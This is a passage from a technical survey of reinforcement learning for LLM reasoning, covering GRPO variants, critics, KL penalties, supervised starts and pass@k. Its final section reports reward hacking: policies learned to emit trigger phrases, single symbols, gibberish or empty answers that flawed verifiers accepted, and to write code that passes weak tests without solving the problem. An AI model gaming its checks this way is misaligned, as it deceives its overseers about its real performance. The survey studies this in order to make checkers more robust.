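| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Averaging the loss over each response, each question's tokens or the whole batch's tokens | Averaging over each question's tokens had the highest ceiling |
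| Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or neither | Similar results |
| Leaving out groups with identical rewards | Higher ceiling |
| Permanently removing questions once the policy solves at least 90% of attempts | Higher ceiling |

They combined the best options into a method called ScaleRL. Then they undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the differences in the ceiling disappeared. With DAPO's loss in place of CISPO, the ceiling was about the same and $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ stayed the same, that version would need about 16% more computation to reach 90% of its total gain. The 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other repairs were in place, but it helped Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model.

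The second round is the better guide. First-round runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the baseline became unstable at about 3,500, when more than 10% of its responses were reaching the length limit. Estimating a ceiling from such a run means extrapolating far beyond the data for a method that was about to break down. In the second round, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curves on the first 8,000 GPU-hours, and results over the next 8,000 closely matched the predictions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason to distrust ceilings from short runs. It reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, and that a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits shorter runs just as well. In mathematics, its forecasts were reliable up to twice the computation used for fitting, but they were less reliable for code and planning.

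The repairs with the best support are using CISPO or GSPO and fixing the numerical mismatch, mainly because they keep long runs stable and need less tuning. Khatri and colleagues could vary CISPO's cap considerably without harm, whereas DAPO's loss needed a carefully chosen clip range. The evidence is weaker for removing the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues correctly described the division's effect, but removing it did not noticeably raise the pass rate.

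ScaleRL does not fairly test Dr. GRPO's main benefit, shorter wrong answers, because Khatri and colleagues scored runs by pass rate and controlled length by interrupting long responses with a sentence telling the model to give its final answer. They also did not test dynamic sampling, because they expected refilling the batch to have much the same effect as using a larger one. Larger batches raised the ceiling on pass rate in their runs, as did allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. With the total number of responses fixed, sampling 32 per question instead of 8 made little difference.

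The longest ScaleRL run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well and put the ceiling at 0.645. The ScaleRL paper puts R1-Zero's training at 100,000 GPU-hours too, on older chips. All of these results come from one research group, mostly from one model size and one set of mathematics problems, and the held-out problems closely resemble the training problems. Runs with smaller batches sometimes kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks.

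By 2026, some of the repairs had become so standard that an algorithm's name no longer reliably indicated which ones it included. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a GRPO objective that already contains DAPO's token-level loss and separate clip bounds. Ding's baseline follows the DAPO recipe but switches off dynamic sampling, the change that had added the most in DAPO's own ablation. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a series of tasks, uses GSPO throughout, citing the instability of token ratios over long interactions. A reported improvement over GRPO may therefore be measured against a rather different algorithm from the one in DeepSeekMath.

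## The critic, the KL penalty and the supervised start: what later runs kept

The repairs to GRPO mostly assumed there would be no critic. After R1, open-source developers largely stopped using one. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons for dropping it as memory, simplicity and the critic's unreliable predictions. But R1-Zero differed from InstructGPT in having no critic, no SFT and a far weaker KL penalty, so its success didn't show which of these changes had helped. Later runs varied them separately. They also reopened the older question of whether reinforcement learning does more than refine what a model can already do.

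### When a critic pays

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close when λ was 1. DeepSeek preferred GRPO because PPO needed this tuning and a second large network to reach about the same accuracy.

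λ has a larger effect in longer responses. At λ = 0.95, the value used in the Tülu 3 runs, the final reward's direct weight shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end, so at 1,000 tokens about 5 × 10⁻²³ of it remains. The training signal for early tokens then depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions, which are hard to get right. Guo and colleagues point out that a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the first half of a response is a poor guide to its final reward.

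In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured how poor the critic's predictions were. After an extensive search for good PPO settings, they trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on GSM8K and MATH. The predictions were biased, and the critic ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance.

They replaced the critic with more sampling. A trainer can feed any partial solution back to the policy, let the policy finish it $K$ times, and average the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$ of the results:

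$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The formula for $\hat V$ is the same as for Math-Shepherd's soft label, but here the current policy writes the completions, and the estimate is used directly in the advantage instead of to train a scorer. Suppose the policy has a 25% chance of solving a problem at the start, still 25% after its first step and 75% after its second, and then makes a mistake in its third step that leads to a wrong answer. With accurate estimates, the three steps get advantages of 0, +0.5 and −0.75. GRPO would give all three the same negative advantage, even though the second step raised the chance of success.

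The extra completions slow each update, but VinePPO still passed the best accuracy of PPO, GRPO and RLOO in fewer updates and up to three times less elapsed time. The method needs more computation as responses grow. Restarting a 10,000-token response from 50 evenly spaced points, with eight completions each, would take about two million tokens if each full response were also 10,000 tokens long. A critic makes its predictions in one pass over the response.

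The cheapest remedy is to keep the critic as a plain baseline by setting λ to 1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B this way, without SFT, a KL penalty or a format reward. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to the same base model, and the results were almost identical:

| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
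|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's run, GRPO | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, PPO with λ = 1 | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |

Hu and colleagues stress that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each of their steps used 8,192 responses. If DeepSeek's run used 512 per step, as R1-Zero did, theirs generated about 1.6 times as many responses in total. Their training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with λ = 1, but rose slowly and fluctuated with λ = 0.95, which agrees with DeepSeek's comparison of λ values.

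In *VAPO*, Yu Yue, Yufeng Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, including members of the DAPO project, argued that a well-trained critic could do better than this. They also started from Qwen2.5-32B. Plain PPO with λ = 0.95 reached only 5% on the 2024 AIME, and its responses shrank until the model answered without reasoning. They blamed this on initializing the critic from a reward model, the choice that had worked best in the Tülu 3 ablations. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. Used as a critic, it predicts more reward as the response nears its end, whatever the tokens are, and this bias adds up over a long response.

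They changed the critic's training in two ways. Before the policy started learning, the critic spent 50 steps learning from the actual rewards of a fixed policy's responses. During training, its targets used λ = 1, so it went on learning from final rewards instead of from its own predictions. For the policy's advantages, they made λ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

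This gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. They also took over DAPO's higher clip bound and token-level loss, sampled 16 responses per question instead of one, and added a small imitation loss on correct responses. Then they removed one change at a time:

| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33% |
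| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45% |
| VAPO without the higher clip bound | 46% |
| VAPO without token-level loss | 53% |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54% |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each question | 55% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

VAPO's length-dependent λ still leaves the policy heavily reliant on the critic. For long responses, the final reward's direct weight at the first token approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, at $\alpha = 0.05$. The weight reaches 37% only in the last 5% of the response. The policy therefore gets nearly all its information about earlier tokens from the critic, which is consistent with leaving out the critic's pretraining having done the most damage.

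DAPO had reached 50% on the same model without a critic. The ten-point difference can't be credited to the critic alone, because the full system also used an imitation loss. But *VAPO* reports 54% even without that loss, and three runs of the full system all peaked at 60 or 61%. However, four of the seven reduced versions scored below DAPO. A critic helped on long responses only once the team had set it up carefully.

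These teams each made their main comparison at one batch size. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI, varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A larger batch averages out noise in the gradient but leaves any bias from the critic in place. They describe each method with two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, and $\nu$ measures its noise relative to the size of that average. With $B$ responses in a batch, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is roughly

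$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

This example uses invented values of $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$ for PPO, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ for GRPO. With 100 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 1,500 responses, both are 0.77. With 10,000, PPO's is 0.80 and GRPO's is 0.95.

The language-model experiments followed this pattern. They used VAPO's formula for λ with three values of α, where a smaller α means more reliance on the critic:

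| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, up to 4,096 tokens | GRPO ahead from about 1,000 responses per batch | Level from about 1,000 | Level from about 256 |
| Work in a computer terminal, up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Level at about 2,000 | Level at about 2,000 |

PPO still led on the terminal tasks with 512 responses per batch, the size of R1-Zero's updates. Wei and colleagues estimate that a critic is worth its extra computation when the budget is small, and that GRPO needs less computation once batches are large enough for the two to perform equally. But their critics had an advantage that most lack. In mathematics, they pretrained the critic and gave it the reference answer and a solution, which the policy did not receive. A baseline can use this information without biasing the gradient, because the information doesn't depend on which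 token the policy picks next. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting.

Tasks with many turns have revived interest in finer-grained credit assignment, with and without a critic. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trains a critic on final rewards with λ = 1, as VAPO does. Late in training, its critic explained more of the variation in reward than plain PPO's did. This doesn't establish that it was more accurate, because each critic was measured on its own policy's rollouts and there was only one run per model size. *ProAct* (2026) adds value estimates from sampled continuations to either PPO or GRPO. *TRCA* (2026) describes several critic-free methods, including GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same recurring state in different attempts, and GraphGPO, which joins the attempts into a graph and credits each move by how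 it relates to successful end states.

The choice between a critic and group averages depends mainly on how much time and compute each response takes. A developer who can generate thousands of short mathematical responses per update loses little by using group averages. If each response takes an hour of work in a terminal, batches will be small and a critic is more likely to be worth the memory it uses.

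### How much a KL penalty restrains

RLHF's designers added the KL penalty partly because they could trust a learned reward only near the reference model. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem stays correct however far the policy has moved, so this reason largely disappears when a checker supplies the reward. The exact solution of the penalized objective also shows that, at its usual settings, the penalty hardly limits a policy trained on checked answers.

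For a single prompt, the objective that Kazemnejad and colleagues, like InstructGPT's team before them, set out to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

As in RLHF, the solution is the reference model reweighted by reward, with $Z$ a normalizing constant:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this for $r(y)$, the reference model cancels:

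$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Now let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reference model be right with probability $p$. The best policy is right with probability $p^*$, where

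$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.5, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A success rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 0.82 to 1, or 45%. With β = 0.1, the 10% rises to 99.96%. R1-Zero used β = 0.001, for which the factor is $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. At that setting, the ideal policy almost always solves any question that the reference model could solve at all.

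The penalty is also weak in each update. GRPO's version can lower a token's advantage by at most β, and a β of 0.001 is negligible beside typical advantages of around 1. It can raise the advantage by 1 only when the policy gives the token about a thousandth of the probability that the reference model gives it.

DeepSeek loosened the constraint further by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only how fast the policy changed. If training reached the exact solution each time, $n$ such rounds would multiply the odds of success by $e^{n/\beta}$, the same as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$. With β = 0.5, a success rate of 10% would rise to 45%, then 86%, then 98%. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contained 26 such intervals. Guo and colleagues explain that the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that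 they refreshed the reference model to balance exploration against stable training.

They also object that PPO applies the penalty to each token, so longer responses usually incur a larger total penalty. Suppose the policy drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.02, as in InstructGPT. The penalty is then 0.2 for a 1,000-token response and 2 for a 10,000-token response, twice the reward for a right answer. This hardly mattered for summaries or short replies, but it could stop a model from learning to reason at length. GRPO, as DeepSeekMath defined it, avoids this effect by averaging the penalty over the tokens in a response. However, it no longer maximizes the objective above, because the true KL divergence between two distributions over responses is a sum over tokens.

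GRPO's penalty has a further flaw, which a small correction repairs. Its estimate $d = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, has the right average, but differentiating it gives the gradient of a different quantity, because the calculation ignores that a change in the policy also changes which tokens get sampled. Multiplying $d$ by PPO's probability ratio $\rho$ takes account of this. At the first update, when $\rho = 1$,

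$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\, d) = d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta + (1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = -\log u\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

which averages to the gradient of the KL divergence at that token. The correction matters most for tokens that the policy has nearly abandoned. If the policy makes a token a thousand times less likely than the reference model does, the original penalty pulls it up with a strength of 999β, and the corrected one with 6.9β. Rare, violent corrections of the first kind are a source of noise in long runs.

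Other teams dropped the penalty. DAPO has none, and neither did the baseline in the ScaleRL experiments. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model: with the penalty in the reward, as in PPO, with the penalty in the loss, as in GRPO, and with no penalty. The run without a penalty had the highest average on their three reasoning benchmarks, and its responses lengthened the most. They got the same result with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model. Dropping the penalty also removes the need for a reference model, which leaves PPO with the policy and the critic, and GRPO with only the policy.

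The best argument for keeping the penalty is that it may protect abilities the checker never tests. In the Tülu 3 experiments, a lower β, which weakens the penalty, usually meant a lower average across all benchmarks, even when the checker's reward was unaffected. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained without the penalty, is a partial counterexample. Its 32-billion-parameter model improved on the base model from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 55.1% to 74.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. But these tests are close to what the run trained, and they don't measure whether a model still follows instructions or holds a sensible conversation. A developer who applies RLVR to a finished assistant has more to protect, because a base model has few such habits to lose.

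The original argument for the KL penalty still applies when training uses a reward model, as in R1's last stage, where DeepSeek relied mainly on keeping the run short to prevent overoptimization.

### Starting without SFT

DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero because the team suspected that human solutions would narrow what the model tried. People usually write down a clean argument and leave out the checking and the false starts, so a model that imitates them may never learn to check its work. For R1, the team put SFT back, but only with a few thousand examples, and mainly for the benefit of readers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how they made these examples:

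1. R1-Zero writes several solutions to each of several thousand problems.
2. The team keeps solutions that have the right answer and a readable format.
3. Annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a natural, first-person style.
4. A language model rewrites more solutions in the same style, using the annotators' versions as examples.
5. Annotators check the results.

The supplement warns that this conversational style is DeepSeek's own design and could lead users to trust the model more than they should.

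R1's training then alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek published scores for each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1 after the first SFT | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| After a second, larger SFT | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
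| R1, after the final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

The base model had scored 15.6% on the AIME at the start of R1-Zero's run, and SFT on a few thousand examples raised that to 59.0%. Those examples came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that SFT is better than reinforcement learning. SFT used little compute to teach the base model what R1-Zero had needed millions of rollouts to find.

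The finished R1 was no better than R1-Zero at olympiad problems, and it scored nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. SFT may have hurt its performance there, but we can't tell from the table, because R1 was also rewarded for the share of its reasoning written in the target language, and DeepSeek found in an ablation that this reward slightly lowers performance. The supervised stages clearly did teach the model to follow instructions.

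Base models can now start reinforcement learning directly, although earlier ones could not, and size doesn't fully explain the change. Zelikman and colleagues could not get STaR to work with GPT-2, even on addition, but Hu and colleagues ran their method on Qwen2.5 models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and the smallest went on to solve 31% of the 500 MATH problems. They also found that their base models, given a suitable prompt, mostly produced the requested answer format before reinforcement learning began. SFT used to teach models that format, but these had already learned it in their earlier training.

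Developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can rarely check what it contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained their own models from scratch in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. To make each problem, a program generates a network of quantities that depend on one another and turns it into a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the answer are right.

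In one experiment, the pretraining data contained problems of every difficulty for one kind of story, but only the simplest two-operation problems for another kind. The researchers varied how common those simple problems were and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on both kinds of story. Models that had seen none of the second kind, or only 0.1%, failed to carry their skill over to it. At 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Complete worked examples of hard problems were unnecessary, but the model needed some acquaintance with the basic pieces. (One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still around 100 million tokens, so "sparse" exposure is relative.)

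Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It uses ordinary next-token prediction or SFT on selected material, often worked reasoning of the kind that reinforcement learning later rewards. Zhang and colleagues point to mid-training as a likely reason Qwen models gain more from reinforcement learning than Llama models do. They cite an experiment in which Llama models with added mid-training on structured reasoning reached results comparable to Qwen's.

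Their own experiment split a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, counting each rollout token as five-thirds of an ordinary training token. On problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-answer accuracy. On much harder problems, using most of the computation for reinforcement learning worked better, though a mixture still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

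These results come from very small models and one artificial type of problem, so the exact proportions may not hold for larger models or other kinds of problems. But they suggest that R1-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero are weaker evidence against supervised training than their names imply. Both teams skipped the SFT stage, but DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had already seen a large amount of written reasoning, so much of the supervised start had moved into earlier stages of training.

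### New abilities or better odds

The InstructGPT paper suggested that reinforcement learning mostly brought out behaviour the model already had, and DeepSeekMath supported this view with measurements. GRPO made the majority vote over many answers more accurate but did not raise pass@k, which means the policy gave its right answers more often without solving more problems.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%:

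| | Pass@1, average | Pass@128 on A | Pass@128 on B | Pass@128, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 100% | 12% | 56% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate with one answer, yet it has almost lost the ability to solve B.

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that RLVR mainly has this kind of effect. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, trained models beat their base models at small $k$, but the advantage shrinks as $k$ grows to about 128, and vanishes on standard mathematics and code benchmarks. Yang Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve. A later theoretical paper, *The Invisible Leash*, supported this conclusion.

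The exact solution of the penalized objective only partly supports this view. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, but a language model gives almost every response some probability. For any problem that the reference model sometimes solves, the optimal policy is more likely to find a solution, so its pass@k is higher for every $k$. The objective therefore gives no reason for pass@k to stall or fall. The obstacle is sampling, because the policy rarely generates a right answer to learn from on problems it almost never solves. Updates from easier problems also change the same weights and may make those rare solutions even less likely.

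He and colleagues have evidence that the loss depends on which tokens the updates reinforce. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but restricted the updates to one class of token at a time, sorting tokens by whether the answer was right and by the policy's entropy at that point. When they reinforced only low-entropy tokens in right answers, the variety of the policy's outputs collapsed, and its pass@256 fell below the base model's. When they reinforced only high-entropy tokens in right answers, pass@32 kept improving. Updates from wrong answers preserved more variety than updates from right ones. Updates that make a policy's likely choices even likelier can therefore shrink the range of problems it solves, but other updates with the same reward need not.

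Critics of the April paper also objected to its choice of tasks. ProRL, a project from 2025 on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported improvements on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly, and several other groups reported that trained models combined skills in ways their base models could not. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides were testing different kinds of problem. Their small models had learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers applied GRPO to problems from various ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128:

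| Test problems | Base model | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Almost always succeeds within 128 attempts | None, whatever the training problems |
| 11–14 operations | Sometimes succeeds | Improves with training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Almost never succeeds | Improves with training on 11–14 operations |

The largest gain, 42%, came from training on problems that the model usually fails but occasionally solves, which Zhang and colleagues call its "edge of competence". The gains disappeared when the problems were too easy or much too hard. Hu and colleagues had earlier done something similar with real mathematics problems, training for their last 100 steps on about 13,000 questions that the model had answered correctly fewer than four times in 64.

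The first row of the table is weak evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing. A model that already solves nearly every problem within 128 attempts has little room to improve on that measure. The same may be true of some standard benchmarks. On others, pass@k overstates the base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 solutions that each ended in a random number would include the right answer 12% of the time. Zhang and colleagues avoided counting such guesses by checking every step.

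Their experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The 15–20 row shows that, after training on easier problems, the policy solved problems that its base model almost never solved. However, this gain depended on operations the model already knew and on a supply of problems it could sometimes solve. Repeating the test in the same form on a large commercial model would require knowing its pretraining data.

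By 2026, the disagreement had narrowed to how often real training runs meet those conditions. The original description of reinforcement learning as refinement still fits much of the evidence from 2024 and 2025 on familiar types of problem. It no longer fits when developers keep supplying problems just beyond the model's reach and the updates preserve enough variety for the model to find an occasional solution. The boundary between refining an ability and gaining a new one also depends on how many attempts are allowed. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has a pass@128 of about 0.01%. A run that raises its success rate to 50% only improves the odds of something the model could already do, but in practice it gives users a new ability.

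## When the check is wrong or can be gamed

Checkers fail in three ways. They reject right answers written in a form they don't recognize, they accept wrong answers, and they apply a rule perfectly when the rule doesn't capture what the developer wanted. A policy trained against a reward model eventually exploits the model's errors, and some researchers believed that rules supplied a reward without errors. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, notes that the developers of the training method PRIME called exact answer matching unhackable.

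### What random errors cost

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a share $e_R$ of right answers and wrongly accepts a share $e_A$ of wrong ones, at random. A right answer then earns $1 - e_R$ on average and a wrong one earns $e_A$, so the gap between them is

$$\Delta = 1 - e_R - e_A$$

If a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.90 for right answers and 0.02 for wrong ones, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.88. If the trainer adjusts rewards only by subtracting the group average, the average update has the same direction but is 12% smaller.

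GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers becomes

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = e_A + \Delta\, p$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are right and $q$ the share that earn the reward. For the same error rates as before:

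| Right responses | Difference with an exact checker | Difference with errors | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 3.60 | 78% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.77 | 88% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.51 | 55% |

On a question the policy solves 5% of the time, 30% of the rewarded responses are wrong, even though the checker accepts only 2% of wrong answers. On a question the policy solves 95% of the time, two-thirds of the rejected responses are right. Random errors therefore slow learning most on questions the policy already solves most of the time.

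As long as $\Delta$ is positive, correct answers become more likely on average. Rad and colleagues model each question as a choice among a few fixed kinds of response, and in that model the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker. At $\Delta = 0$ the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and training switched from improving the model to making it worse at about the predicted value of $\Delta$.

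Real runs stop long before they reach the eventual outcome. In the same experiments, the model reached a pass rate of 20.8% with clean rewards. At $\Delta = 0.3$ it reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances. According to the formula, false acceptances do more harm when most programs are wrong, because they affect more responses and raise the standard deviation further.

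The formula is less reliable across models. In *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on the 500-problem MATH subset, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although $\Delta$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress at that value.

### Error rates in mathematics

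In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how often checkers make mistakes. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, sampled responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label each response right or wrong. Human annotators agreed closely with its labels on a sample of 1,000. When three popular rule-based checkers graded responses from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, 78% on the hardest dataset, and less than 60% on a set of general science questions.

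A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of software. *Checking the Checkers* tested four configurations of widely used checkers on rewritten answers that were provably equal to the reference. The most tolerant configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Answer keys are also imperfect. When another team built a set of deliberately wrong labels from a model's failed answers, 16.4% of the labels were actually correct.

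A neural network can recognize more forms of an answer, but it also lets more wrong answers through. The review gives these rates, the last from a test that used artificially corrupted answers:

| Checker | Rejects right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH problems | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, on MATH problems | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
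| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of check. The rule checks every response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks only those the rule rejects. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone, but training took 25.7% more time. Longer training did not close the gap. On the science questions, where the rule accepted only 47% of right answers, the hybrid's lead grew to 3.6 points.

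These false rejections fall on particular notations and on answers that are hard to write down, rather than at random, which is one reason more training doesn't remove their effect. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong learned verifier becomes much more important as answers become harder to check.

### Errors that a policy can repeat

A checker that systematically accepts wrong answers is far more dangerous than one that systematically rejects correct ones. A policy can sometimes avoid those rejections by learning the notation that the checker accepts, which does little harm.

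Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a stock phrase, and the checker always accepts them even though they are all wrong. Half of the other responses are right. Overall, the checker accepts only about 2% of wrong answers, the same rate as in the random example. With random errors, no kind of wrong answer earns more than 0.02 on average, but here the responses with the phrase always earn 1, as much as right answers do.

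On this question, right answers are 50 times as common as the phrase, so the phrase is unlikely to take over. On a question that the policy almost never solves, the phrase may be the only thing that earns a reward. The phrase also earns a reward on every question, while each right answer earns one only on its own question, so updates from thousands of questions all reinforce it. As more responses use the phrase, the checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers. If half of all responses use it and half of the rest are right, that share is 67%. Once every response uses the phrase, all rewards are equal, so GRPO's advantages are zero and the rewards do nothing to move the policy back.

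*Checking the Checkers* covers a controlled experiment that planted such flaws in the checker for some arithmetic tasks. With a clean checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted any response containing a particular common word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a flaw tied to a less favourable phrase, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much more reward the trigger earned than an honest attempt.

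Policies also find flaws that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small verifier in their hybrid, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses. It recognized 62% of the right answers that the rule had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, because the policy had learned to submit a single symbol or gibberish that the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, hardly better than the rule alone. The verifier caused no such collapse before it was fine-tuned, though direct attacks fooled it too. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original verifier's flaws.

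In another study in the review, a language model judged the answers, and 94% of the policy's responses shrank to a stock opening line with no solution. Ten runs on MATH used a different judge, and five of them collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Whether a policy learns an exploit is partly luck, so one run without an exploit is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

A verifier can also get worse as the policy improves, because stronger models write more plausible mistakes. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

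### Programs that pass without solving the problem

Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong programs, because they try a program on only a few inputs. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, 80-fold, pass rates fell by as much as 19 to 29%. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects and ask for a bug fix that passes the project's tests. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A language model can write more tests to close such gaps, but in the same study, 61.9% of the tests written this way were defective and rejected the correct fix.

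Weak tests don't always do much damage. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one team found leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. Each flaw in the tests was presumably specific to one problem, so the policy learned no trick that worked everywhere.

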